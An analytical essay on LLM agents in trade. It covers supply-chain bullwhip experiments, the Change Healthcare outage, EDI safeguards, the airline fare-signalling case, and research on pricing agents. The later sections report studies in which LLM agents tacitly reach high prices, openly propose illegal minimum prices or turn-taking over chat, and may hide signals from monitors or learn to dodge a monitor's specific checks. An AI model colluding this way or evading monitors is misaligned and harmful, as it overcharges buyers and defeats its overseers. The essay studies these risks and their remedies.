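In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to LLM agents. Some had lower average costs than teams of students, by 33% for agents running on GPT-5 mini and 77% for agents running on Qwen-3 4B, a small open model. But costs could vary widely between games played under identical conditions. GPT-5 mini's costs averaged 3,927 over 30 games and reached 8,644 in the worst one.

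The researchers then kept customer demand at four units every week. The agents' orders still varied from game to game, with more variation further up the chain and in later weeks. Customers can't have caused this variation, so the agents were creating it themselves and then amplifying it.

Asking the model 10 or even 100 times and using the most common answer didn't make orders more stable. Long and colleagues attribute this to the model's poor ordering habits, such as overreacting to unfilled orders and ignoring goods already on the way. A vote among copies of the same model repeats those habits, as it would repeat a shared misreading of an order form.

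Two other changes did help Qwen-3 4B. One capped each agent's total spending at twice total customer demand. The other was extra training in which the agents learned from costs across the whole chain.

| Version of Qwen-3 4B | Average cost | Variation between games | Highest cost in 30 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| With spending cap | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
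| Trained on the whole chain's experience | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

Training each agent separately on its own costs produced worse results than no training. This is worrying for real trade because independent companies will probably tune their agents to their own costs and won't want to give a supplier the figures needed for joint training, though a spending cap doesn't require them to share those figures.

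Sharing the current week's customer demand reduced costs by 7% for Qwen-3 4B, 18% for GPT-5 mini and 38% for the older GPT-4o mini. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis helped GPT-4o mini even more, but the more advanced models did worse with it than with the current figure alone. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes an experiment by Croson and Donohue with human participants, in which sharing inventory information reduced the bullwhip effect but didn't eliminate it.

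These were simulated chains with one product, and the models were fairly small or old by late 2026. Stronger models would probably order more sensibly. The failure of separate training is harder to dismiss because it comes from each agent's objective.

### The Change Healthcare outage

Change Healthcare is an American clearing house that passes standard medical claims, payment notices and insurance eligibility checks between healthcare providers and insurers. It handled about 15 billion transactions a year before criminals attacked it in February 2024.

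Andrew Witty, then chief executive of Change's owner, UnitedHealth Group, described the attack to Congress that May. On 12 February, the criminals used stolen login details to enter a remote-access portal that didn't require a second proof of identity. Nine days later they released ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. UnitedHealth disconnected Change's systems to keep the attack from spreading, which also stopped the flow of claims.

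The American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals in March. Of these, 94% reported financial harm and 74% reported effects on patient care, including delays in authorising treatment. A third said the attack had disrupted more than half of their revenue.

All of this could happen even when every message was correct. A hospital could send a claim with correct syntax and codes and still not be paid. It could tell from missing receipts that its claims weren't getting through, but it would still need another way to send them.

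LLM agents could create similar hubs. If thousands of companies' purchasing agents use one model provider, an outage at that provider would stop them all, even if the companies use different networks and banks. The coordinator in Kim and colleagues' centralised teams poses the same problem on a smaller scale because the whole team depends on it, although it also catches errors that independent agents would pass on.

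### Checks, rejections and duplicates

The most direct way to stop a wrong item is to check every message when it enters a new company. As with the brush order, the check needs a separate source. Comparing an order with the chain's original stock record could expose an error made at any step in between.

Frequent checks also stop correct orders. If each of ten checks wrongly rejects 1% of correct orders, and the mistakes are independent, the checks together stop nearly 10% of correct orders. A company that handles 1,000 orders a day would have to review almost 100 of them unnecessarily. Strict checks make sense before steps that are expensive to undo, such as dispatching a lorry, and lighter ones make sense elsewhere.

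Rejecting a doubtful order without acting on it, as the European EDI agreement requires, limits the damage to one step. But the buyer still needs the paint, so an LLM agent may reword the order until the supplier's software accepts it, or buy from another supplier. A rejection should therefore include a reason, and after one or two failed attempts the agent should have to pass the order to a person.

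The delay can also feed the bullwhip effect. If reviews and resubmissions add a week to a four-week delivery time, the bound for one stage rises from 2.5 to about 3. Strict checking can therefore reduce the number of wrong orders while making correct orders more erratic. Neither checking nor rejection will catch a bullwhip directly, because each order is valid and reflects what the buyer wants.

Duplicates become a bigger risk when a hub fails. A hospital might submit a claim through Change, then on paper, then through another clearing house, and the insurer can recognise the copies only by the claim's number or contents. Eberhardt and Habiba similarly require that an agent recovering from a crash not turn a repeated action into a second commitment.

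Software that detects duplicates by comparing the contents of orders can mistake a legitimate order for a copy. A shop that orders 40 cases of white paint every Monday sends nearly identical orders, and careless software could discard the second one. A purchase order number that stays the same through every retry avoids this, but it doesn't prevent a double order when an agent gives up on one supplier and orders from another. To prevent that, the agent has to cancel the original order and wait for confirmation before placing the new one.

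### Limits, halts and reversals

Quantity limits help against both wrong items and amplification, because they work regardless of why an order is too large. A cap of 80 cases would stop the paint chain's mistaken order for 4,000, and it would also limit an agent that over-ordered in response to signs of a shortage. Like a spending mandate, the cap needs to apply to a running total, or an agent could place 50 orders for 80 cases each.

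Individual caps do less against a reaction by the whole market. If a dozen chains normally order 40 cases each and a false report makes them all order 80, total orders rise from 480 to 960 without anyone breaking a limit. The supplier could ration scarce paint by past purchases instead of current orders. Chains would then gain nothing by exaggerating their orders, although a fast-growing chain would get less than it needs.

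Setting the cap is the difficult part. Long and colleagues based theirs on total customer demand, which they knew because they had designed the game. A real company has to estimate demand, and after a flood its customers may want three times as much paint as usual. Sending large orders to a person for approval is safer than refusing them, if someone is available to review them.

Chen and Samroengraja modelled a factory that supplies several shops in *Order Volatility and Supply Chain Costs* and found that a policy that steadies the factory's orders doesn't necessarily reduce total costs. For example, a shop may save more on transport by ordering full lorryloads than the factory loses from the uneven orders.

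A halt stops all messages of a given kind until people have found the problem. It can keep a wrong item or an attack from reaching more companies, but UnitedHealth's decision to disconnect Change shows the harm a broad halt can do. A supplier whose agent starts misreading units could instead stop automatic acceptance for only the affected products and keep taking other orders.

A halt can also set off a bullwhip effect when it ends. If a chain that sells 40 cases a week can't order for two weeks, it may order 120 in the third. The supplier could mistake this for a jump in demand, particularly if all its customers do the same. Restarting gradually and marking the orders as a backlog would reduce that risk.

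Reversal messages are meant to undo earlier actions. In X12, a buyer can ask to cancel an order by sending a purchase order change message, the 860. This works well if the supplier hasn't acted on the order yet, but if it has already placed its own order with a manufacturer, that second order still stands. Each order would need a reference to the one that caused it so that people could tell which others to cancel.

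Forecasting software also has to exclude the cancelled order. Suppose the supplier averages eight weeks of orders, seven for 40 cases and one for the mistaken 4,000. The average is 535 cases a week, so a supplier that holds four weeks' stock would aim for 2,140 cases instead of 160. If the cancellation corrects the sales record but not the forecast, the mistake keeps causing orders for weeks after everyone thinks it has been fixed.

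### A second route

A company that relies on a single hub needs to prepare another way to send its messages before an outage, because checks and limits won't help once the hub has stopped working. After the attack on Change, the US government told Medicare's contractors to speed up EDI enrolment for providers that were switching clearing houses, and to accept paper claims. Medicare also advanced more than $3 billion to providers, which kept many of them supplied with cash but did not move their claims.

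A second clearing house means another contract, another set of tests and possibly another dialect of the same standard. It also gives criminals another system to attack. A hospital could send 5% of its claims through the second one in normal times to check that the connection works. The second clearing house still might not have enough capacity if every hospital switched to it on the same day.

The two routes also need to fail independently. If each is down 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both are down only 0.01% of the time. If both depend on a cloud service that is down 0.5% of the time, both are down at least 0.5% of the time.

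For an LLM agent, a second route could be a second model from another provider. This might also help with wrong items, because two different models are less likely than two copies of one model to share every misreading. But the backup may interpret the same instructions differently, so the company would have to test it with its trading partners as carefully as the first. For routine orders, a plain EDI program with fixed reorder levels may be a better backup, since it can keep the shelves stocked without a language model.

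## Collusion through shared message systems

Standard formats and fast, reliable delivery help trading partners understand each other, but they can also help competitors raise prices together. In a case that began in 1992, the US government accused most of the country's large airlines of using the data system that published their fares to fix prices.

### The airline tariff case

The Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP), which the airlines owned jointly, collected fares from nearly every US airline at least once each working day. It passed them on to the airlines and to the reservation systems that travel agents used. The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1992), filed with a civil lawsuit against ATP and eight airlines, alleges that since at least April 1988 the airlines had been negotiating through three ordinary features of this data:

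- A first ticket date, the future date on which a fare was supposed to go on sale.
- A last ticket date, the date on which a current fare was supposed to end.
- A footnote designator, a short code such as "A" or "32" that pointed to the note containing the dates. By putting the same code on fares for different routes, an airline could show that they belonged together.

In a typical proposal, an airline filed higher fares with a first ticket date two weeks away. A competitor could agree by filing the same fares with the same date, or make a counteroffer by filing different ones. The airlines postponed the date for as long as they disagreed, and the increase took effect once they had all filed it. Nobody could buy the new fares until then, so an airline lost no passengers by proposing them. A Continental employee wrote that an increase could be "delayed again and again until we have the full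 cooperation" of the other carriers.

The Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al., Proposed Final Judgment* (1994) describes an exchange from April 1989. American had offered discounts on a few flights a day between Dallas and Chicago, and Delta then offered them on all its flights.

| Filing | Meaning, according to the government |
|---|---|
| American matches Delta on all its flights, with a last ticket date a few days away | American doesn't want the discount to continue on every flight |
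| American also files the discount for two flights only, with a future first ticket date | This is the limit American wants |
| American files the same fares, footnote code and last ticket date between Dallas and Atlanta, two of Delta's hubs | American will withdraw these if Delta limits its Dallas–Chicago discount |
| Delta withdraws its discount and files a new one for two flights | Delta accepts |
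| American withdraws the Dallas–Atlanta fares before their last ticket date | The date was a message to Delta, not to customers |

A Delta employee called the Dallas–Atlanta fares an "obvious retaliation". The government said the deal raised the price of a return ticket between Dallas and Chicago by up to $138 for many travellers. None of these filings needed free text, and all of them would have passed a syntax check.

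The government counted more than fifty such agreements. Its economic expert estimated that one of them cost passengers at least $11 million on 29 of the roughly 400 routes it affected. MLex's *US DOJ reaches antitrust settlement with United, American, Alaska airlines* (1994) reports that the government put the total at over $1 billion in higher fares between 1988 and 1992.

These claims never went to trial. United and USAir settled on the day the government sued, and the other defendants settled in March 1994, without any of them admitting a violation. American denied the allegations and said that its pricing was legal and that it was settling to avoid the burden and expense of a trial.

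Filing fares in advance also had an innocent origin, since regulators had once required it to give themselves time to review each change. The government gave this history as one reason for bringing a civil case instead of a criminal one in its reply to a public comment, published in the Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994).

The comment came from a traveller, Michael London, who had saved money by waiting for cheaper fares that his travel agent could see in advance. The government replied that airlines could still sell cheap tickets for future travel, as long as customers could buy them immediately. It also considered the advance dates too unreliable to help anyone, since they proved wrong 54% of the time. That is a good answer about the dates as the airlines used them, but reliable notice of a price change would still help buyers.

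### What the settlement banned

The settlement banned first ticket dates. Airlines could use last ticket dates only in limited cases, such as for an advertised promotion or to match another airline's sale. They also had to stop using empty or duplicate footnotes, codes that linked fares on different routes, and fares filed solely to communicate a plan. ATP could no longer show fare changes to airlines before sending them to the reservation systems. The ban lasted ten years.

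A letter attached to the settlement lists tactics that remained lawful. An airline could raise its fares on Friday and withdraw the increase on Sunday if its competitors hadn't followed. It could also respond to a competitor's low fare on one of its important routes with a low fare on one of the competitor's important routes. The Department of Justice accepted these tactics because customers could buy the fares, so an airline that raised its prices risked losing sales for at least a day. The settlement therefore made proposals more expensive but didn't prevent them.

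The airlines could also use other fields. In 2004 American paid a $3 million penalty over a claim that it had used the first *travel* date in a similar way. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Settles Civil Contempt Claim Against American Airlines Inc* (2004), American published a stricter advance-purchase rule that applied only to later travel, which meant little to customers but greatly reduced the risk of losing them to competitors. In a statement in Breaking Travel News, American said it disagreed with this interpretation and had settled without admitting wrongdoing.

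A ban on one field is therefore easy to get around. The settlement also prohibited sharing "any other information" about planned fares. That wording covers new fields, but applying it requires someone to judge what a filing is for.

### Why fast, visible prices help a cartel

The Department of Justice argued that competitors coordinate more easily when they can find terms that suit them all and can detect and punish anyone who cheats. A simple model shows how much the speed of detection matters.

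Suppose n equal suppliers share the paint market and together earn £1 in each period at the cartel's price. Each gets 1/n. Let d be the discount factor, the value now of £1 earned in the next period. A supplier that keeps to the cartel's price forever gets:

(1/n) × (1 + d + d² + …) = (1/n) / (1 − d)

A supplier that cuts its price slightly takes the whole market until the others notice, k periods later. They then start a price war that leaves nobody with any profit. The cheat gets:

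1 + d + … + d^(k−1) = (1 − d^k) / (1 − d)

The cartel can hold if cheating earns no more than cooperating, which means:

d^k ≥ 1 − 1/n

With two suppliers, d has to be at least 0.5 if detection takes one period and at least 0.84 if it takes four.

The discount factor also reflects the chance that the arrangement will end, for instance because a new competitor arrives or the buyer changes how it purchases. If that chance is 10% a week and interest is negligible, d is 0.9 a week, and the longest delays the cartel can survive are:

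| Suppliers | Longest delay before the others notice |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 weeks |
| 3 | 3 weeks |
| 5 | 2 weeks |
| 10 | 1 week |

Agents that check every competitor's price each minute would detect a price cut almost immediately, so even ten suppliers could sustain a high price. If a platform hid prices for a month, undercutting the high price would be profitable in a market with three suppliers, but not in one with two.

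The delay matters much less in a very stable market. If nothing threatens the arrangement and interest is 10% a year, two suppliers could sustain a cartel even if cheating took seven years to discover. The model shows only that a cartel can survive. The suppliers still have to settle on a price, which was the purpose of the airlines' alleged messages.

### Pricing agents that cannot communicate

LLM agents can reach high prices without exchanging messages. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents set prices for competing sellers over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and kept notes for the next round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest cooperating.

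The researchers tested two versions of the prompt with GPT-4, running each 21 times. In one, they stressed profit and told the agent not to undermine it. In the other, they noted that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher with the first, sometimes higher than a monopolist would charge.

Updated versions of the paper add a February 2026 test of GPT-5.2, using the prompt that stressed profit. Each unit cost the sellers 1.

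| | Average price |
|---|---|
| Competitive price | 1.47 |
| GPT-4, prompt mentioning lower prices | 1.69 |
| GPT-5.2, prompt stressing profit | 1.79 |
| Monopoly price | 1.92 |

GPT-5.2's average price was 71% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, but its profit was only 43% of the way. The median price was lower, at 1.72, so a few runs with excessively high prices may explain some of the difference.

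The agents may be colluding, or they may just be bad at competing. Their notes sometimes mentioned a wish to avoid price wars. To test whether this affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier rounds, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and reran them. Prices rose by about 0.04 on average. A sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by about the same amount, so the notes do influence what the agents charge.

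There is less evidence that the agents punish each other. When a competitor cut its price by 10 cents, an agent with the prompt that stressed profit cut its own by only about 1 cent in the next round. When an agent with this prompt faced one whose prompt mentioned lower prices, the second agent charged less and earned more. A well-run cartel would have made charging less unprofitable. A company could therefore gain by giving its agent a more competitive prompt, at least until its competitors did the same.

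Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion broadly, as any high prices that learning algorithms reach without their designers intending it. Whether the agents respond to the prices they see makes no difference to a buyer paying 1.79, but it matters for choosing a remedy, because hiding prices only helps if the agents respond to them.

In another test, the researchers told the agents that earlier profits were better than later ones, which in theory should make cheating more attractive. But the average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents mentioned price wars more often. The detection-lag condition may therefore not predict well how current LLM agents behave, even though it describes what a perfectly calculating seller would do.

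### Different models and better rules

Two sellers that use the same model might reason alike and settle on the same high price without any contact. A buyer could ask its suppliers to use different models, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. Fish and colleagues still found high prices when the sellers had different prompts. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that pairing a large model with a smaller one could even reinforce collusion, because the larger agent set a high price and the smaller one followed.

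Companies can also have an LLM write a pricing rule in advance instead of having it choose each price. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), people and several open models designed complete rules for a repeated pricing game. GLM-5, with its reasoning mode on, reached higher prices than the human participants or any other model. If this result holds for other models, better reasoning could make the problem worse, and companies wouldn't avoid it by replacing a live agent with fixed rules.

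All of these markets were artificial. In Fish and colleagues' main tests, two sellers faced fixed costs and simple demand, and no new competitor could enter. The results held when demand changed randomly and when quality differed, but they were not tested against a large buyer that, like the hardware chain, could negotiate, delay an order or find another supplier.

### Agents with a chat channel

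When LLM agents can message each other, some propose openly illegal deals. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes repeated auctions with three buyers and three sellers, all LLM agents. Each agent was told to maximise its profit over eight rounds. Sending messages was optional, and the prompt didn't suggest coordinating.

Agents from every major developer tested agreed on minimum prices or took turns winning. The model o3 read the records and scored the illegality of each agent's conduct from 0 to 10. The share of games with a score of at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4, with Claude Opus 4 at 36% and o3 itself at 51%.

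These percentages don't estimate how often real companies' agents would break the law. According to the prompt, the agents were only executing trades and another system handled risk checks, which may have encouraged them to ignore legal concerns. The post reports no human check of o3's scores, and the models are old by late 2026. The messages themselves are stronger evidence, because in some of them a seller set an exact minimum price and asked the other sellers to agree.

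*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) reports that sellers running on GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet colluded more when they could message each other. Regulatory oversight reduced the collusion, but pressure to act urgently could sustain it even under oversight. This suggests that a company should test its agent near a deadline or when sales are below target, as well as in calm conditions.

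### Instructions, fines and public records

The most detailed trial of a remedy used a different kind of market. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, had two firms choose how much to produce of two products. The firms could collude by dividing the market, with each concentrating on one product. The researchers tested six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash under three sets of rules, with 90 runs of each:

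- No rules against collusion.
- A written ban on collusion in each agent's prompt.
- An outside program that watched the market and gave a warning, then fines, then a suspension. Firms could regain good standing, and the program kept a permanent log of its actions.

Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the runs without rules and 5.6% of those with the outside program. The average score, on a scale from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe collusion), fell from 3.1 to 1.8. The written ban did not reliably reduce collusion.

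The reasoning behind the fines is simple. If p is the chance of being caught, S is the cost of the penalty, and G is what a firm gains from colluding, then collusion doesn't pay when:

p × S ≥ G

If a supplier earns an extra £100 by colluding and has a 20% chance of being caught, the penalty has to be at least £500 to deter it.

The trial leaves some doubt about why the program worked. The program looked for the same signs of market division that the researchers used to measure success, so the firms may have learned to avoid those signs specifically. The firms also received a notice about their status and possible penalties in every round. These reminders might have had part of the effect even without fines, but the trial didn't test that.

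Other studies found that instructions alone can work well against collusion. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), pricing agents told to maximise profit and avoid collusion ended up charging about 1.47, the competitive price in Fish and colleagues' market. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, a similar instruction left prices 28% to 30% below the competitive level in three set-ups and 2% below it in a fourth.

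An instruction can lower prices so far that few companies would keep it. In Fish and colleagues' market, a price 29% below the competitive level would barely cover the cost of the goods, which would remove most of the profit. These results come from agents that set prices, while Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' firms chose quantities, so the studies don't directly contradict each other. A written ban is easy to add and worth including, but a buyer can't check whether a supplier's agent has one or obeys it.

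### Limiting messages between competitors

Companies that bid for the same order rarely need to talk to each other, so a trading platform can remove free-text messages between them with little disruption. This would stop agents from proposing a minimum price in plain language, but it would not have changed how Fish and colleagues' agents behaved, because they had no way to send text.

Structured fields can carry proposals too, as the airline case suggests. A platform should therefore give senders as few arbitrary choices as possible. For example, it could assign reference numbers itself, reject empty notes, and remove internal codes before showing a price to anyone else. Language models can also hide signals in text that looks ordinary, so a monitor who reads the messages may still miss a cartel.

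A separate channel between the buyer and each supplier goes further, because the suppliers can't address each other. But the buyer may still pass information between them. The chain's agent may get a lower price by telling one supplier that another has offered £44, but over many weeks such disclosures could let the suppliers work out who is undercutting whom. The chain could instead ask for a better offer without naming a figure.

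In the LessWrong experiment, agents also made deals between buyers and sellers when sellers could not message other sellers and buyers could not message other buyers. A buyer and a seller would agree on their bids beforehand to make sure they traded with each other. The post counts this as collusion. Some of it looks like ordinary negotiation, although it defeats the purpose of a sealed auction and may exclude other sellers. A rule against coordination would therefore need to let a buyer and a seller agree on a price.

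Some competitors have good reasons to communicate. Two small paint suppliers might bid together for an order that neither could fill alone. The airline settlement made a similar exception for fares that two airlines offered jointly. A platform could open a channel for a specific joint bid, record the messages, and close the channel afterwards.

### Announcements of future prices

A ban on announcing future prices would stop suppliers from testing a price increase before risking any sales. It helps mainly against explicit collusion, but it also removes a convenient way to coordinate without an agreement. Fish and colleagues' agents didn't need advance announcements, because each could see what the other had charged in every earlier round.

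Buyers also lose advance notice of price changes. If the hardware chain knows that paint will cost 5% more from March, it can adjust its budget or order early. The suppliers could still warn their own customers privately, although a customer may repeat the warning to a competing supplier.

Another option is to allow announcements but make them binding. In 2016 the European Commission accepted commitments from 14 container shipping lines that had regularly announced price increases. Each announced price became a binding maximum, and a line couldn't announce it more than 31 days before it took effect. Customers can plan around such a price, and it is less useful for negotiating with competitors because a line can't raise it if they agree to a larger increase.

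If announced prices are binding only as maximums, a line can still lower its price again when no other line follows its increase. Making the announced price a minimum as well would prevent this, but it would be worse because it would stop lines from competing through discounts.

### Delayed and combined price data

Delaying price data makes cheating more profitable, so it can weaken both tacit and explicit collusion. It works best where a supplier can't tell from its own sales that someone has cut prices. It works less well in the weekly auction for the chain's paint order. If the suppliers have agreed to take turns winning, one that loses on its turn knows immediately that another has cheated, even without price data.

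The chain could make cheating more tempting by auctioning a whole year's paint at once, with weekly deliveries. A supplier that broke the agreement would then win a year of orders before the others could respond. If the arrangement has a 10% chance of ending each week, as before, the discount factor from one auction to the next falls below 0.01, far under the 0.5 that two suppliers need to sustain collusion. But the chain would be tied to one supplier for a year, and the losers might leave the market.

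Combining suppliers' price data helps prevent collusion only if there are enough suppliers. If a platform publishes the average price of two suppliers, each can work out the other's price from the average and its own. With five suppliers, a £5 cut by one lowers the average by £1, and the others can't tell which one made it. They may still see that somebody is undercutting the agreed price and start a price war, but that would benefit buyers.

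Both methods conflict with comparison shopping. Buyers want to see today's price from each named supplier, and a month-old average is almost useless to them. A platform could show current prices to buyers and older, combined figures to suppliers, but a supplier can pose as a buyer or ask one for the prices. The platform would have to verify its buyers' identities and watch for accounts that request many quotes without ordering.

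### Sealed bids

Sealed bidding hides each supplier's offer from the others until the buyer chooses. This makes it harder for a supplier to respond to rivals' offers during the auction, but it doesn't stop suppliers from agreeing beforehand who should win.

The payment rule affects whether suppliers gain by cheating on a collusive agreement. In the second-price auction described earlier, the lowest bidder wins but receives the second-lowest bid. Three paint suppliers have costs of £41, £43 and £46, and the chain will pay up to £50. They agree that the first will bid £41 and the others £50, so the first wins and receives £50. If the second supplier cheats by bidding £43, it still loses. It could win only by bidding less than £41, and would then receive £41 for paint that costs it £43. Nobody gains by cheating in this auction, so the agreement needs little enforcement.

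In an ordinary sealed auction, the winner is paid what it bid. The first supplier has to bid close to £50 for the cartel to get the same price, so the second can bid £49, win the order and make £6 a case. An auction that makes honest bidding easy for simple agents can therefore make collusion easier to sustain. A buyer with only two or three suppliers would probably do better with an ordinary sealed auction.

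The information a platform reveals afterwards also matters. In another test, Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 agents compete in repeated auctions to buy an item. After each round, each agent received its result and the lowest bid that would have won. Agents told in their prompt that lower bids bring higher profits often bid well below the item's value. Each earned an average of 11.5% of that value, compared with 0.6% for agents told instead that higher bids win more often.

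Publishing every bid after the award would help a cartel check that its members kept their promises. But keeping the results secret makes it harder for the public to detect a buyer that favours a friend. Government buyers often have to put openness first. A private company could tell each supplier only whether it won, and let an outside auditor see the rest.

### Logs for an auditor

The logs that companies keep for disputes can also help an auditor look for collusion. They are most useful for finding explicit deals, because a message proposing a minimum price is strong evidence by itself. If the agents never communicated, the auditor has to work from prices, costs and the agents' instructions. High prices could come from collusion, but also from expensive raw materials or a shortage.

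An LLM agent's written reasoning is another clue to collusion, but an unreliable one. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models and concluded that monitoring their reasoning is not a sufficient safeguard. One model kept prices above the competitive level even though its reasoning closely matched its decisions.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) suggests that regulators may have to examine agents' instructions, reasoning and responses to different market histories, as well as their code and results. To test those responses, an auditor could start a copy of each supplier's agent from an earlier point, give it a competitor's price cut, and see whether it competes or tries to restore the higher price. Suppliers may be reluctant to share the records needed for this test.

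Access to the logs should be limited, because a complete public record would give competitors the fast, detailed price data that helps a cartel. The program in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' trial reported warnings and fines, and a real platform could publish those while keeping individual bids private. But a buyer that can't see the bids has to trust the auditor, and a corrupt auditor who could see everyone's prices would be well placed to organise a cartel.

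### Competition law and pricing software in 2026

American and European law deal much better with shared information than with agents that independently learn to charge high prices. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Similar prices alone don't violate it, even if each seller knows that the others will follow. If two suppliers' agents behaved like those in Fish and colleagues' experiment, a court would still need evidence of an agreement.

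Software that pools competitors' private data is easier to challenge. In 2024 the Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that it used confidential data from competing landlords. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' private data when recommending a rent, and could train its models on such data only if it was at least 12 months old. The age limit is the same remedy as delaying price data, though a trading platform would probably choose a much shorter delay.

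Competitors don't necessarily break the law by using the same software. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Las Vegas hotels had restrained trade by separately licensing the same pricing software. By that stage, the plaintiffs weren't accusing the software's maker of sharing one hotel's confidential information with another. Paint suppliers that rent the same LLM would have a similar defence if the model's provider kept each supplier's data separate.

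Some states have gone further. Since 1 January 2026, California law has explicitly prohibited using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and pressuring another company to adopt the algorithm's recommended prices. New York has restricted software that coordinates rents among landlords. Federal officials have also warned companies against blaming their software. Daniel Glad of the Department of Justice said in a May 2026 speech that "'The model did it' is not compliance," as quoted by Fish and colleagues.

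In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between competitors and "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines apply this prohibition to companies that share sensitive information through a common algorithm. But Article 101 doesn't prohibit a company from independently adapting to its competitors' prices, so tacit collusion between separate agents is difficult to punish there too.

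The European case closest to agent messaging is *Eturas* (2016), about Lithuanian travel agencies that used the same booking system. The system's administrator sent them a message announcing a limit on online discounts, and the software then applied it. The Court of Justice held that a court could presume that agencies which knew about the message had taken part in collusion, unless they distanced themselves, for example by objecting clearly or reporting it. Proof that the administrator had sent the message was not enough to show that an agency knew its contents.

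An LLM agent would probably read such a message within seconds, and it might reply "Thanks, noted" to be polite. Nobody at the company would have seen the proposal, but the company's records would contain something that looks like agreement. A company could reduce this risk by using ordinary software to block messages from competitors. If a proposal arrives anyway, the agent should refuse it in writing, keep the message and pass it to a person, who can decide whether to report it.

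## Whether the lessons of EDI carry over

The case for applying EDI's rules to LLM agents rests on four premises:

1. EDI reduced errors in trade between companies.
2. Its message rules caused the improvement.
3. LLM agents fail for reasons that the same rules address.
4. Companies would adopt the rules at a cost they can bear.

The argument requires all four. For example, if EDI worked only because the companies already knew and depended on each other, giving strangers' agents the same receipts and code lists would achieve little.

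### Did EDI reduce errors?

EDI probably reduced errors, although researchers have measured savings more often than errors. *Business Value of Information Technology* (Mukhopadhyay, Kekre and Kalathur, 1995) analysed a decade of data from Chrysler's assembly centres, allowing for differences in production volume, the mix of cars, the complexity of parts and engineering changes. Better exchange of information with suppliers saved about $60 per vehicle. Preparing and sending documents electronically brought the total savings to more than $100 per vehicle, or $220 million a year.

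Some of the $60 saving may have come from speed rather than from preventing errors. A plant can keep less stock when its staff know exactly which parts are on which lorry, even if its suppliers never make a mistake.

*Impact of Electronic Data Interchange Technology on JIT Shipments* comes closer to measuring errors. It examines car suppliers that deliver "just in time", shortly before the assembly line needs the parts. Investment in sharing delivery schedules and connecting the companies' computer systems was associated with significantly fewer shipment discrepancies.

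The evidence from other industries was mixed. In *The impact of electronic data interchange on delivery performance*, Ahmad and Schroeder called the research inconclusive even after companies had used EDI for several years, and suspected that differences between companies had distorted earlier results. After controlling for company size, product range, unstable production, just-in-time delivery and quality management, they found that companies that used EDI more had better delivery performance.

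All of these studies measure costs or deliveries. If a supplier shipped 120 cases of brushes instead of 120 brushes because of a wrong unit code, the error would appear in such data as one more bad shipment. The studies therefore support the claim that EDI made trade more reliable, but they don't show how much it reduced misunderstandings.

### Rules, relationships and clerks

It is much harder to show that the message rules caused the improvement, because Chrysler changed several things at once. According to *Chrysler in the 1990's*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Houston, the company had 1,600 outside suppliers shipping to 14 plants. The plants had cut their stock from five days' worth to 48 hours' worth and removed more than $1 billion of inventory. Just-in-time delivery and EDI both contributed to these reductions.

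Chrysler was also a very powerful customer. *Implementing EDI under Suspicions of Coercion*, from the same university, reports that by 1989 Chrysler required its suppliers of materials to use X12. A supplier that depended on Chrysler had a strong reason to get its shipments right, whatever message format it used.

The trade was also fairly narrow. In the just-in-time study, shipments got substantially worse as parts became more varied and as trading partners came from more diverse industries. An LLM agent that buys anything from anyone would face both conditions.

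People also caught errors that the rules missed. For *Electronic Data Interchange and Small Organizations* (1995), Iacovou, Benbasat and Dexter interviewed managers at seven small companies in British Columbia in 1993. The five companies that didn't yet use EDI all planned to receive messages on a separate personal computer, print them and process them by hand. A clerk who sees an order for 120 cases from a customer that normally buys ten can call to check, and if the clerk catches a mistake this way, EDI seems more reliable than it is.

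Alternatively, EDI may have helped mainly by making frequent, small orders practical. INFORMS's *Study* (2000) describes research on groceries and other everyday goods with fairly predictable demand. Companies that used information technology to shorten delivery times saved 22% on average, and those that used it to make smaller batches saved 21%. Using checkout scanners and EDI to tell manufacturers about shops' sales and stock improved results by only 2.2%. This suggests that much of the benefit of electronic trade had little to do with what the messages contained, though the research concerned the value of sharing information and so doesn't show that receipts or code lists were useless.

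Some evidence supports the rules. One of the seven Canadian companies sold office furniture and bought 60% of its goods from a single supplier, which installed its EDI system, maintained it and trained its staff. The software turned the salespeople's room layouts directly into orders. The manager said this had eliminated errors and reduced the need for clerks to enter orders. Although the supplier was important to the company, the errors stopped when people no longer had to retype the orders.

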